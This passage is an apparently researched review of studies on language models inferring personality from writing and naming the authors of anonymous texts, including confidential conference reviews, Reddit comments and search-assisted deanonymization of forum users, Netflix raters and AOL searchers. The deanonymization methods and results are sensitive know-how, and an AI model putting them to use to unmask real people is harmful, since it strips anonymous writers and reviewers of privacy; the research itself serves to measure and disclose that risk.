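By the same formula, a model that predicted everyone's true level perfectly would still correlate at only √0.79, or 0.89, with the questionnaire. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.29 would correctly pick which of two random people has the higher self-rating 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. At 0.89, it would be right 85% of the time. So noise in the questionnaire explains only a small part of why a model scores 0.29 rather than 1.

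The correction can't remove errors that people repeat each time they take the questionnaire. People who overrate their own tidiness will probably do so again two months later, so the questionnaire will count as reliable. If they also sound tidy in their writing, the model's estimate will match their questionnaire score even though both are wrong.

### GPT-4 and Facebook updates

The 0.29 correlation comes from Peters and Matz (2023), *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 adult Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The users were 24 years old on average, and 63% were women. The models read each user's 200 most recent status updates, about 3,400 words in total, in batches of 20. For each batch they rated the five traits from 1 to 5, with no examples or task-specific training.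 The researchers ran everything three times and averaged the ratings.

GPT-3.5's guesses correlated with the self-ratings at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4's at 0.31. The correlations ranged from 0.22, for GPT-3.5 on conscientiousness, to 0.33, for GPT-4 on openness. GPT-4 did better on every trait, but none of the five differences was statistically significant. The guesses improved with more text, though most of the correlations came close to their maximum long before the 200th update.

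Peters and Matz describe this accuracy as similar to that of models trained specifically to infer personality. The trained models they cite did slightly better, averaging 0.37 on text from the same source. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025) reports correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for the Big Five, using models trained on Reddit comments. On the same collection, models predicted gender with over 90% accuracy and age with a correlation of 0.7. These methods seem to infer much less about personality than about demographics from a person's writing.

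A model might guess personality by first guessing gender. In the Facebook sample, women rated themselves higher than men on neuroticism, so a model's guesses could correlate somewhat with these ratings just because it could tell women from men. Peters and Matz checked this by rescaling the guesses so that men and women had the same average and spread. The correlations barely changed, and they barely changed when the guesses were rescaled by age group either. The models were therefore picking up differences between people of the same gender and similar age.

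Both models made larger errors for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. But the correlations within each gender did not differ significantly, so the larger errors are not clear evidence that the models infer women's personalities better.

A likelier explanation is that the models guessed higher scores for women than for men on some traits. Both models rated women as far more agreeable than men, although the women's self-ratings were only slightly higher. Because both models underestimated agreeableness on average, the higher guesses for women were closer to their self-ratings. The same probably happened with conscientiousness. GPT-4 overestimated extraversion, so its higher guesses for women were further from their self-ratings, and its errors were indeed larger for women. Women's higher neuroticism was the largest gender difference in the self-ratings,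 but it did not appear in the guesses.

The results for age are less consistent. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, and smaller ones on agreeableness, but GPT-4's errors did not differ by age. "Older" means above the median age of a sample mostly in their twenties, so these results are weak evidence of how models judge people of 60.

### Facebook friends

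Peters and Matz also had ratings of 68 of the users from Facebook friends, based on a ten-item questionnaire. The friends' ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' self-ratings, almost the same as GPT-4's guesses across the full sample. The researchers conclude that the models are on a par with human observers, even though the friends knew the users.

Still, this comparison is rough. With 68 people, a measured correlation of 0.30 on one trait is compatible with a true value between about 0.07 and 0.50. The friends' questionnaire also had only two items per trait. If its reliability was 0.6, its random errors alone would have reduced a correlation of 0.39 to 0.30. But each of the models' scores was an average of 30 ratings, which removes much of the random error. Friends who filled in a longer questionnaire might well have beaten both models.

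On conscientiousness, the models' guesses agreed with the friends' ratings more closely than either agreed with the users' own ratings. The models and the friends may share a stereotype about what conscientious people post. They may also have noticed something the users didn't see in themselves, in which case the self-ratings are the wrong standard for judging the models' guesses on this trait.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) is the usual source for the claim that computers know people better than their friends do. The computer in that study judged people from their Facebook Likes, the pages and products they had clicked to endorse, and not from anything they had written. Because Likes are very different evidence from prose, the result doesn't show how well a language model infers personality from writing.

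Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven language models score people's Big Five personality traits from transcripts of their speech. One group had recorded their passing thoughts, and the other had kept short daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as "established benchmarks", including the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others. Averaging the scores of several models worked best.

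*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, reports that it had more than 160 participants and that the models often matched self-ratings better than friends or family do. It also states that the study did not test the models against friends or family. Both statements can be true if the human figures come from earlier studies of other people, but that comparison is much weaker than having friends rate the same participants. The tasks also differed, because the researchers told the models to answer the questionnaire as the speaker would, which means predicting the speaker's self-image, while a friend filling in a questionnaire normally describes what the person is like.

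### Strangers who read the same letters

Derner and colleagues compared how GPT-3.5 and human readers judged personality from letters by 155 Czech adults, chosen to match the country's population in gender, age and education. Each participant wrote four letters of about 190 words: a job application, an invitation to join a holiday, a complaint and an apology. Two university graduates without psychology degrees learned what the five traits mean and then rated the writer of every letter. GPT-3.5 rated the letters on the same scales. Someone close to each participant also filled in the full questionnaire about that participant.

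The table gives the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted rating and the self-rating. Lower is better. GPT-3.5's figures are for the most accurate of four prompts. The first column of figures gives the error from predicting the sample's average self-rating for everyone, which equals the standard deviation of the self-ratings.

| Trait and scale | Same score for everyone | Partner | First reader | Second reader | GPT-3.5 |
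|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (0–4) | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Agreeableness (0–4) | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| Conscientiousness (0–2) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Neuroticism (0–4) | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Openness (0–2) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

GPT-3.5 had smaller errors than both readers on every trait except conscientiousness, where the second reader did slightly better. Derner and colleagues call its performance competitive with the human raters'. But giving everyone the same score would have beaten GPT-3.5 and both readers on all five traits, and the partners on four. A low error can therefore come from cautious guessing. GPT-3.5's extraversion scores were only about half as spread out as the first reader's, so its mistakes were smaller. *From direct scoring to cue integration*, a study of personality guesses from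 spoken answers, also warns that error figures alone don't show whether a model made meaningful predictions or just kept its scores near the middle.

We can separate the two by working out the correlations that these errors imply. For self-ratings x and guesses y,

error² = SD(x)² + SD(y)² + (difference in means)² − 2 × r × SD(x) × SD(y)

Derner and colleagues report every term in this equation except r for the full set of letters. Solving for r and averaging over the five traits gives about 0.04 for GPT-3.5, 0.07 for the first reader, 0.04 for the second and 0.41 for the partners. Neither the model nor the readers could infer much about a writer's personality from a single short letter, while the partners, who knew the writer, did far better. The team's own rank correlations were also weak for the model and the readers, and GPT-3.5's exceeded 0.2 only for particular combinations of trait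 and letter, such as extraversion in the apologies.

GPT-3.5 also tended to give flattering scores. The first reader recognised high neuroticism in 60% of the letters by people who rated themselves high in it, the second in 41%, and GPT-3.5 in 6–31%, depending on the prompt. On Facebook updates, its guesses were instead too low on agreeableness and too high on neuroticism. The difference might arise because people try to make a good impression when they apply for a job or apologise to a friend.

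Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a German experiment in which ten people and six chatbots judged the same 140 self-descriptions, half written by humans and half by language models. Both groups could infer personality traits to some extent, but the chatbots rated the human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human readers did. When asked whether a person or a model had written each text, the people were right 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%, although the two best chatbots did about as well as the average person.

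None of these studies shows a language model clearly ahead of any group of human judges at telling people's personalities apart. Given 200 updates, GPT-4 did about as well as Facebook friends who answered ten questions. It probably did worse than people as close as the Czech partners, although that comparison is between studies in different countries that used different questionnaires. GPT-3.5 made smaller errors than trained strangers but ranked writers no better. Wright and colleagues' results suggest that newer models may have overtaken friends, but confirming this would require ratings by the participants' own friends.

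### Diaries, interviews and the room that is left

Diaries seem to reveal more than status updates. Ringwald and colleagues studied 108 people who spent about a minute a day for two to three weeks describing the most significant event of their day. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem, such as persistent negative emotion and poor impulse control, which are related to the Big Five but not the same. The models' average scores for each person correlated with that person's self-reports at 0.42 on average, ranging from 0.32 to 0.61 and highest for negative emotion. For day-to-day changes within each person, the average correlation was 0.28.

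The 0.42 is not directly comparable with the 0.29 for Facebook. The statistical method behind the 0.42 estimated each person's underlying average and allowed for daily noise, so it already made part of the correction described above. The diary prompt also asked people how they had behaved and felt, and the self-reports covered the same days. Someone who writes in a diary that the day was miserable will probably say the same on that evening's questionnaire, so a model can predict the answer with little inference.

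Studies using interviews have reported both very low and very high correlations. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and several trained models on interview transcripts and found only correlations below 0.26. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, averaging almost 3,000 words each. GPT-5 mini, working from instructions alone, gave weak and inconsistent results. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews, along with the speakers' questionnaire scores, and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness.

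Training on labelled answers also helped in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, where models with this training agreed most with self-ratings and models without it agreed least. This suggests that text contains more information about personality than a model uses when it answers a question without such training. Because the best scores depend on this extra training, they don't show what a model learns from predicting text.

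The 0.718 is also high enough to need another explanation. Zhu and colleagues measured each trait with only two questions. By the ceiling formula, even a perfect judge could reach 0.718 only if those two questions had a reliability of at least 0.52. If their reliability was 0.65, the lowest for any trait on the much longer Czech questionnaire, the model's guesses would correlate at 0.89 with the speakers' true conscientiousness, which would be extraordinary for a judge who had heard only a few minutes of talk about coping with stress.

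The participants came from five earlier studies, each with its own interview questions. The studies covered firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. A trained model could easily recognise a firefighter from the transcript and, if firefighters scored differently from students on average, predict the typical firefighter's score. An untrained model would not have those averages to draw on. Calculating the correlation separately within each group would show how much the model had learned about individual speakers.

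## Naming the individual who wrote a text

GPT-4 judged personality from Facebook updates about as well as friends did. Newer models can read one unsigned text and name its author, which sounds much harder. Desai and colleagues measured how often this works, using 18,677 texts and five main models.

Each model received the text and instructions to list its clues, weigh them, name the author and state its confidence. It could not search for information and had no writing samples to compare, so it had to rely on the text and its memory.

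Models may have been trained on older published writing with the author's name attached, so the team chose texts where this was impossible or very unlikely. The largest set was the 15,136 reviews for ICML 2020, which the conference never made public. Six researchers, four of whom co-wrote the paper, donated another 398 confidential reviews. The other texts were signed journal reviews, papers on language processing, short stories, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words, all published after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its knowledge cutoff is in June. The team removed bylines, biographies, acknowledgements and similar identifying details, but left in references to the author's own work.

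### Results by model, length and confidence

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Donated reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| New papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
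| New stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| New journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Fable 5.2 did best on every kind of text. On Reddit it named almost twice as many users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Fable 5.2 was set to reason more, which may explain some of that gap.

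The rows differ in how strictly they were scored. A model got credit for a paper if it named any of the co-authors, so a paper with six authors had six correct answers. For the ICML reviews, the team accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2's score falls from 55.4% to 50.1%, although a manual check found few false matches under the looser rule.

AI-written text lowers Fable 5.2's accuracy on journal reviews and papers. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews and 30 of the 120 papers as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for under 4% of those reviews, presumably because they contain little of the reviewer's own writing. Without the AI-labelled texts, its accuracy rises to 39% on journal reviews and 57% on papers. On the 34 papers that Pangram labelled entirely human-written, Fable 5.2's accuracy was 85%.

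The percentages also count texts, and some people wrote many of them. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of Reddit comments, but the figure is 24% when each user counts equally, because the most active users are easier to name and contributed more comments. The ICML figure is likewise 55% of reviews, and the share of reviewers named may differ.

Fable 5.2 named the author more often when the text was longer. It named the author of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. It named the author of 68% of the ordinary donated reviews, but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are shorter summaries of other people's reviews. Both differences could have other explanations, since well-known authors may publish longer stories, and only two people wrote all the meta-reviews. Still, longer texts should help, because each additional sentence gives more evidence about the author.

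Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. On the public texts, it named the right author 27% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged 17%. Its confidence was at least 25% for a quarter of these texts, and it named the right author for 87% of those, which implies only 7% for the rest. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence averaged 43%, but it was right 5% of the time. Earlier versions of the two models differed in the same way in the exam-answer study.

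The team also ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments. It named the right user in all five runs for 25% of the comments and in no runs for 63%. The result varied between runs for only the remaining 12%. When it was wrong, it often changed its answer from one wrong username to another. Fable 5.2 seems either to recognise a writer fairly reliably or to guess.

### Why well-known writers are easier to name

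The writers a model recognises differ from the others mostly in how familiar the model is with them. No one outside the companies can search these models' training data, so Desai and colleagues instead gave a model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3.

Fable 5.2 named the right person in 0% of cases for ICML reviewers it rated 0, and in 76% of cases for those it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of the stories by writers it rated very familiar, but 20% of those by writers it rated moderately familiar.

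A score near zero at the bottom of the scale is almost inevitable, because a model can hardly produce a name it has never learned. The rise among people it does know is more informative. Guessing famous names when unsure could raise the score a little, but with thousands of plausible answers such guesses would rarely be right, and they could not produce a score of 76%.

Familiarity also predicts success better than simple measures of how much someone has published. When one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified is compared with one that it did not, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time, counting ties as half, and more recent posts 78% of the time. One model's ratings also predict another model's success. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 35% of the journal reviews by people whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar, and 4.5% of the rest. This suggests that the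 ratings reflect something about the writers, most likely how much public text exists by or about them.

Other measures show the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 2% of comments by people who had not posted in that forum during the previous year, 13% for those with up to 50 posts, and 69% for those with more than 500. It named the author of only 4% of stories by writers with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, but named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings.

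None of this proves that exposure in training is the cause. Famous novelists may be famous partly because their prose is distinctive, and people who post 500 times in one forum may have unusual expertise. For the ICML reviewers, the team counted how often each name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large open collection of training text. This count had a modest correlation of 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 named that reviewer, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers and 0.11 for citations. An experiment that added one person's writing to a training set and left out another's would settle this, but the companies would have to run it.

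More reasoning helped most with writers the models knew a little. On a sample of 442 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named about 88% of the users it knew very well, however much it reasoned. For users it knew a little, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, or to 44% if we count only comments it answered at both settings. This group had only 19 accounts, so the exact gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also improved most on accounts they knew a little. Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models more with rare facts than with common ones.

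The model may have learned the information about a little-known user through prediction, but it retrieved that information only after a long chain of reasoning, and developers train models to reason like this in post-training. The study did not test any base models, so it doesn't show whether prediction alone teaches the skill.

### Topic, citations and style

A model might name a paper's author based on who works on the subject, without recognising anyone's writing. The team tested this with Opus 5.5 on the 34 papers that Pangram labelled human. In two versions, the team asked the model for an early-career and a senior researcher who work on the problem, and counted the answer as correct if either was a co-author. In the third, it gave the model the full text and asked who wrote it.

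| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers with at least one author named (%) |
|---|---|
| Five keywords for the topic | 12 |
| Title and abstract | 53 |
| Full text | 76 |

So a broad topic is rarely enough to identify an author, but a precise description of the research often is. Opus 5.5 could name an author from the title and abstract alone in about half of the cases, probably because it knew who had been working on that exact problem. Giving it the full text added another 23 percentage points, or about eight papers. Writing style may explain those, but the full text also contains more technical detail and the citations in the body, so the difference is not a measure of style.

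Journal reviews are a better way to separate topic from writing, because many people are qualified to review a given paper. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, and 28% of the time from the review itself, so most of the clues were in what the reviewer wrote.

Some of those clues are obvious, such as reviewers recommending their own papers. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, in most cases with the reviewer's name in the citation. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 80% of these and 17% of the others, so self-citations can explain at most about a quarter of its correct answers on journal reviews.

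The team's ethics approval did not cover running this check or the tests of topic and style on the ICML reviews, so the team did not run them. The 55%, the paper's best-known number, therefore has the fewest controls. Some ICML reviewers must have cited themselves too, but nobody has reported how many.

To test how much Opus 5.5 relied on style, the team had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to hide each author's style while keeping the content. Opus 5.5 then tried again to name the authors.

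| Texts | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Donated reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| Journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 |

On papers, Opus 5.5 kept nine-tenths of its accuracy after rewriting, so it must have relied largely on content. On the donated reviews it lost more than three-fifths, which suggests that style mattered much more there. The loss on stories was surprisingly small, but plot, setting and theme survive a rewrite, and some of the author's manner may too. Very familiar authors remained easy to name. Of 34 stories by such authors, Opus 5.5 attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The rewriting may also have blurred some of the content, in which case the table overstates how much style mattered.

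### Recalling, recognising and inferring

Naming an author can involve three different abilities. A model may recall a stored text and its author, as with the opening of a famous novel. It may recognise a familiar writer in a text that was not in its training data. Or it may infer facts about an unfamiliar writer, as GPT-4 did from the mention of a hook turn.

Recall can't explain these results, because the texts were either confidential or newer than the models' training data. Nineteen of the 398 donated reviews had appeared online, but without their reviewers' names, and they were too few to affect the results.

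In most of the successes, the models seem to have recognized the author's style. Fable 5.2 attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to the novelist Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence. It gave reasons much like those a devoted reader of Oates might give: sentence fragments without subjects, sentences that begin with "For", menacing speech without quotation marks, and the way this style matched the story's subject matter.

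Inference can also help a model name an author. A reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* mentioned being mainly a wellbeing researcher and took a specialist's position on whether economic growth makes people happier. Fable 5.2 also detected British spelling and slightly non-native syntax, and it named the right person with 27% confidence. If its explanation is accurate, it first inferred what kind of person wrote the review and then recalled someone who fitted. The last step required information about the researcher, but not necessarily training on much of their writing.

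The explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Desai and colleagues used web searches to check more than 5,000 outside facts that four of the models gave in their explanations for ICML reviews, and found support for about 96% of them. This shows that the facts were mostly true, but not that the models used them to reach their answers.

The scoring also gives no credit for correct inferences about a writer unless the model names the right person. If a British wellbeing researcher wrote a review and the model names a different one, it has inferred the writer's field and country but scores zero, the same as if it had named a Brazilian chemist. A low score on unknown writers is therefore weak evidence that models can't infer anything about them. Unlike the naming tests, which measure recognition, the tests of age, gender and native language measure that ability.

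The ability to recognise an author fits the account of prediction as a mixture over authors. A model that has learned how someone writes can use that knowledge to predict their next word, to imitate them, or, through Bayes' rule, to recognise them. If the same knowledge supports all three, a model should be able to imitate the same writers it can recognise.

The team tested this by giving Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and asking it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written the comments. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments. It did so for 9 of the 219 familiar accounts that it had failed to identify, and for none of the 149 accounts that were neither familiar nor identified.

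So the model needs some knowledge of how or what a person writes, beyond their username. But the same model wrote and judged the imitations, so it could recognise its own caricature of a user, such as a favourite topic it always brings up, even if the user's friends would find the imitation unconvincing.

The ICML result also gives a rough estimate of how much knowing a reviewer's name would help a predictor. If all 3,342 reviewers had written equally many reviews, an accuracy of 55% would require a review to carry at least 5.5 bits of information about its writer on average, by the same inequality used for the bloggers. The upper limit is log₂ 3,342, or 11.7 bits. For a review of 500 tokens, knowing the reviewer's name in advance would therefore reduce an ideal predictor's loss by about 0.01 to 0.02 bits per token. This is a tiny part of the total loss, although inferring the reviewer from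 the text could reduce it by more, as in the worked example with two types of writer.

### How people might compare

Desai and colleagues did not ask people to name the authors, so their study can't show that models do it better than people. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* did test people, the twenty researchers who ranked the true author first in only 11% of cases. In the paper's main test, Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, did so in 42% of cases. Both the researchers and the model chose among five candidates after reading only a title and abstract.

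The human readers did worse than random guessing, so their score can't serve as a baseline for this apparently large advantage. For each reader and paper, the researchers took the smallest group of candidates to whom the reader had given at least half of the total probability. These groups contained 1.94 of the five candidates on average. Random groups of that size would include the true author 39% of the time, but the readers' groups did so only 22% of the time. Spreading probability over several candidates can't by itself explain a result worse than random. The wrong candidates, whom the researchers chose for their expertise in the topic, may often have been better known than the real author. With only 100 judgments, chance may also have played a part.

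The comparison was also slightly uneven. The people judged machine-learning papers, while the model judged papers from many fields and was more accurate on medical papers than on computer science papers.

Qwen's own result depends heavily on the candidates. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, Qwen's groups included the true author 84% of the time. When they were experts with very similar research, drawn from a second database, the groups grew to an average of 2.78 candidates and included the true author about 51% of the time. Random groups of that size would include the author 56% of the time, so Qwen did no better than chance when all five candidates worked on nearly the same thing. This agrees with the evidence from Opus 5.5 that titles and abstracts identify authors through their research topics.

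Language models can also be compared with earlier systems, cited by Desai and colleagues, that identified who wrote a paper 73% of the time from its text and references. Such systems generally choose among authors whose papers they were trained on, which is much easier than producing a name without a list of candidates. Still, they show that papers could be traced to their authors before frontier models existed.

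A fair test of human readers would use people who know the possible writers. For example, senior researchers could try to name the reviewers of papers in their own field and say how well they know each person named. They might do very well on close colleagues, whose unpublished drafts no model has seen. In the donated reviews, Opus 5.5 named the writer for 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior people, but 23% of those by the other four. A colleague might identify both groups equally well.

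On the public texts, Fable 5.2 correctly named about 225 Reddit users, 54 story writers and 318 journal reviewers at least once, working from single texts without a list of candidates. These nearly 600 people include C++ programmers, novelists and scientists in dozens of fields. Even without a human baseline, this is strong evidence that the model can recognize more writers than any one person could, though not that it recognizes any of them better than a close colleague would.

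### Systems that can search

A model depends less on already being familiar with an author once it can look people up. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested systems that summarise what someone has written and then search for a person who fits. They started with people who had openly linked their accounts, so they knew the right answers, and then removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers.

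In one test, a model with web access tried to find the real identities of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

In a second test, which needed no web access, the system received a person's LinkedIn profile and had to find their Hacker News account in a fixed collection. With 1,000 accounts, it found 68% of the matches at a setting where 90% of its answers were right. With 89,000 accounts, it found 55%. An older method that compared lists of skills, employers and cities found 0.1% in the main version of the test.

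The team also tried the system on people who had not linked their accounts. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The team selected 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and the system proposed names for 11 of them. The team checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right. No official list of answers exists, so this number is less certain than the others.

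These success rates probably overstate the risk to the average user, since people who link their accounts tend to reveal more about themselves. Lermen and colleagues also argue that the systems do not necessarily exceed human ability, because a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, though at a higher cost. They did not time any investigators or measure their accuracy, so this too is a judgment without a human baseline.

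In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from film ratings instead of prose. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 two ratings by a Netflix customer, with the dates and often the scores slightly altered, and asked it to find that customer among 1,000 anonymous records. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time. A matching method designed by hand in 2008 scored 56.0%, or 60.2% with more allowance for wrong dates. With eight ratings, all the methods were right at least 97% of the time.

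In a second test, Ko and colleagues gave a Gemini model with web access 40 anonymous search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The model named ten people whose identities the team could confirm from public sources. Nobody knows how many of the other 30 it could have identified.

These systems may matter more for privacy than a model that works from memory, because they can identify people who are missing from the model's training data. They are weaker evidence of what a model learns from predicting text. A search engine or database supplies much of the information, while the model plans searches, compares records and decides when the evidence is good enough, all of which post-training can improve. GPT-5 could write and run programs to compare the film ratings. Success at that task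 shows skill at matching data and doesn't require understanding the people who watched the films.

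## What models trained only on prediction can do

Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of more than half of the ICML reviews, but like nearly all the models in the previous sections, it had gone through post-training. Scores from such models don't show how much of the skill comes from training on prediction. Researchers can learn more by testing base models, or by looking for facts about authors in a network's internal activity.

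### What post-training adds and hides

A base model may follow a question with another question, as in an exam paper. Post-training teaches it to answer instead, which can raise its score without teaching it anything about the subject. Wen and colleagues found that this effect can be large. They asked a small Llama base model whether solutions to maths problems were correct, using a prompt designed to make base models act like assistants. It was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. After training on labels it had produced itself, it was right 77% of the time.

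Post-training may also teach part of the skill. Developers' example answers can include judgments about writers, and reinforcement learning can reward long chains of reasoning that end in the right answer. Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped Fable 5.2 name little-known Reddit users. A base model has no particular tendency to reason at length before naming someone.

Post-training can also hide the skill. Refusals made two of the three models in the single-tweet test almost useless. Post-training may also change which clues a model relies on, so that it does worse than before even if it answers every question.

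A fair comparison would give a base model and its post-trained version the same prompt and score the probabilities they assign to the possible answers instead of the text they write. *Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, that would use these probabilities where possible. Models would infer facts about authors by choosing from fixed options and pick authors from a list, then repeat both tasks after researchers had masked names, shuffled sentences or paraphrased the text. Some texts would come from recruited writers whose work no model had seen and others from public blogs, which would help separate inference from memory. Human readers and older style-counting software would provide baselines. When the post appeared, its author had not begun the work and did not expect to for at least a year. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, which has entries from 2026, lists no results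 from the benchmark.

### Bloggers whom base models have named

The best-known example involves the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI never released to the public. An experimenter gave it a forum comment by Gwern, followed by the words "comment by". The model assigned about 92% probability to versions of Gwern's name. When the experimenter gave it a comment by the AI researcher Beth Barnes on the same post, it assigned about 6% to hers.

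The 6% for Barnes is arguably the more impressive result. Her name was about 1,100 times more likely after her own comment than after someone else's, a gain of 10 bits. Gwern's name was only about 35 times more likely after his own comment than after hers, a gain of 5 bits. His probability could hardly have risen further, because the model already gave him up to a 3% chance of having written Barnes's comment, a sensible starting guess for someone with more than 11,000 comments on the forum. Both comments replied to the same post, so the post's subject can't explain the gains, though what each person chose to say about it might.

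The experimenter also tried davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff. With this model, each writer's name became only about four times more likely after that writer's own comment. This suggests that stronger predictors are better at recognising authors, but two comments are far too few to measure how much better. Other users have described GPT-4's base version recognising them from a draft, usually without recording how often it named the wrong person. The public version of GPT-4, an ordinary assistant, could recognise Gwern too, naming him in all ten tries of one informal repeat.

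A later example seems to favour base models more clearly. The blogger dynomight asked ten chat models who had written a post that was not yet public. Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5 Opus were right, and five of the others named Scott Alexander, another blogger. A reader then gave the post to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with "Author:" added at the end. It answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", and gave much the same answer in a couple more tries.

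The extra letters are a clue to how it did this. The blog once had a subscribe form with the name spelled that way, so old posts in the training text may have ended with that string. If so, the model only had to predict what usually comes after a post like this one, and didn't need to understand a question about authorship.

The test compared different models with different prompts on a single post, so it only weakly supports the conclusion that people discussing it drew, that post-training makes models worse at recognising authors. The only chat model from Meta was Llama 4 Maverick, which is not a post-trained version of Llama 3.1. The test also did not measure how often the base model gives the same name for other people's posts. When dynomight repeated the question and ruled out Scott Alexander, Claude was right again, Kimi K2 answered "A", and the other eight were still wrong. A further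 test could have a chat model repeat a text exactly and then keep writing, which makes it behave more like a base model. dynomight had already used this method to improve chat models' chess.

### Larger tests of base models

The gender test by Wen and colleagues is better evidence, because it used a base model and real authors who had reported their own gender. The model labelled its own training examples, starting from a handful of pairs of blog posts with random labels. The procedure added more pairs one at a time, giving each the label to which the model assigned the highest probability given the existing labels. It also revised earlier labels and removed contradictions, such as labels that credited both posts in a pair to the man. The team then trained the model on the resulting labels, which expressed one consistent idea as measured by the model's own predictions.

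The model reached 79.7% accuracy without any outside labels, compared with 80.5% after training on the true labels and 77.0% after training on labels from GPT-4o. It must therefore have already learned the relevant differences between men's and women's writing in pre-training. In a control test that supports this, the team invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model could not have predicted, and the same procedure did no better than chance.

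Commercial chat models did worse on the gender test when the team asked them directly, but they had no examples or training on the task, so this doesn't show that post-training had damaged the skill. Llama may also have seen some of the blogs in training, because they come from a 2006 research collection.

*LLM One-Shot Style Transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to identify a text's author without asking a model about the author. The researchers had a chat model rewrite each text in the plainest possible style. They then showed a base model a candidate author's text next to its plain version, followed by the plain version of the disputed text, and measured the probability it gave to the disputed text's original wording. They did this for every candidate and chose the one whose example made that wording most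 likely. The disputed text's plain version already supplies its content, so the example helps mainly by showing the candidate's style.

In effect, this measures how much a sample of each candidate's writing lowers the loss. The method generally worked better with larger base models. On fan fiction, where the true author was sometimes missing from the list of candidates, two models with 1 billion parameters were right 63% and 65% of the time, while one with 4 billion was right 74% of the time and one with 8 billion 75%. An earlier system trained specifically to compare authors' styles scored 59%. Larger models did no better on corporate emails, perhaps because that collection contains many errors.

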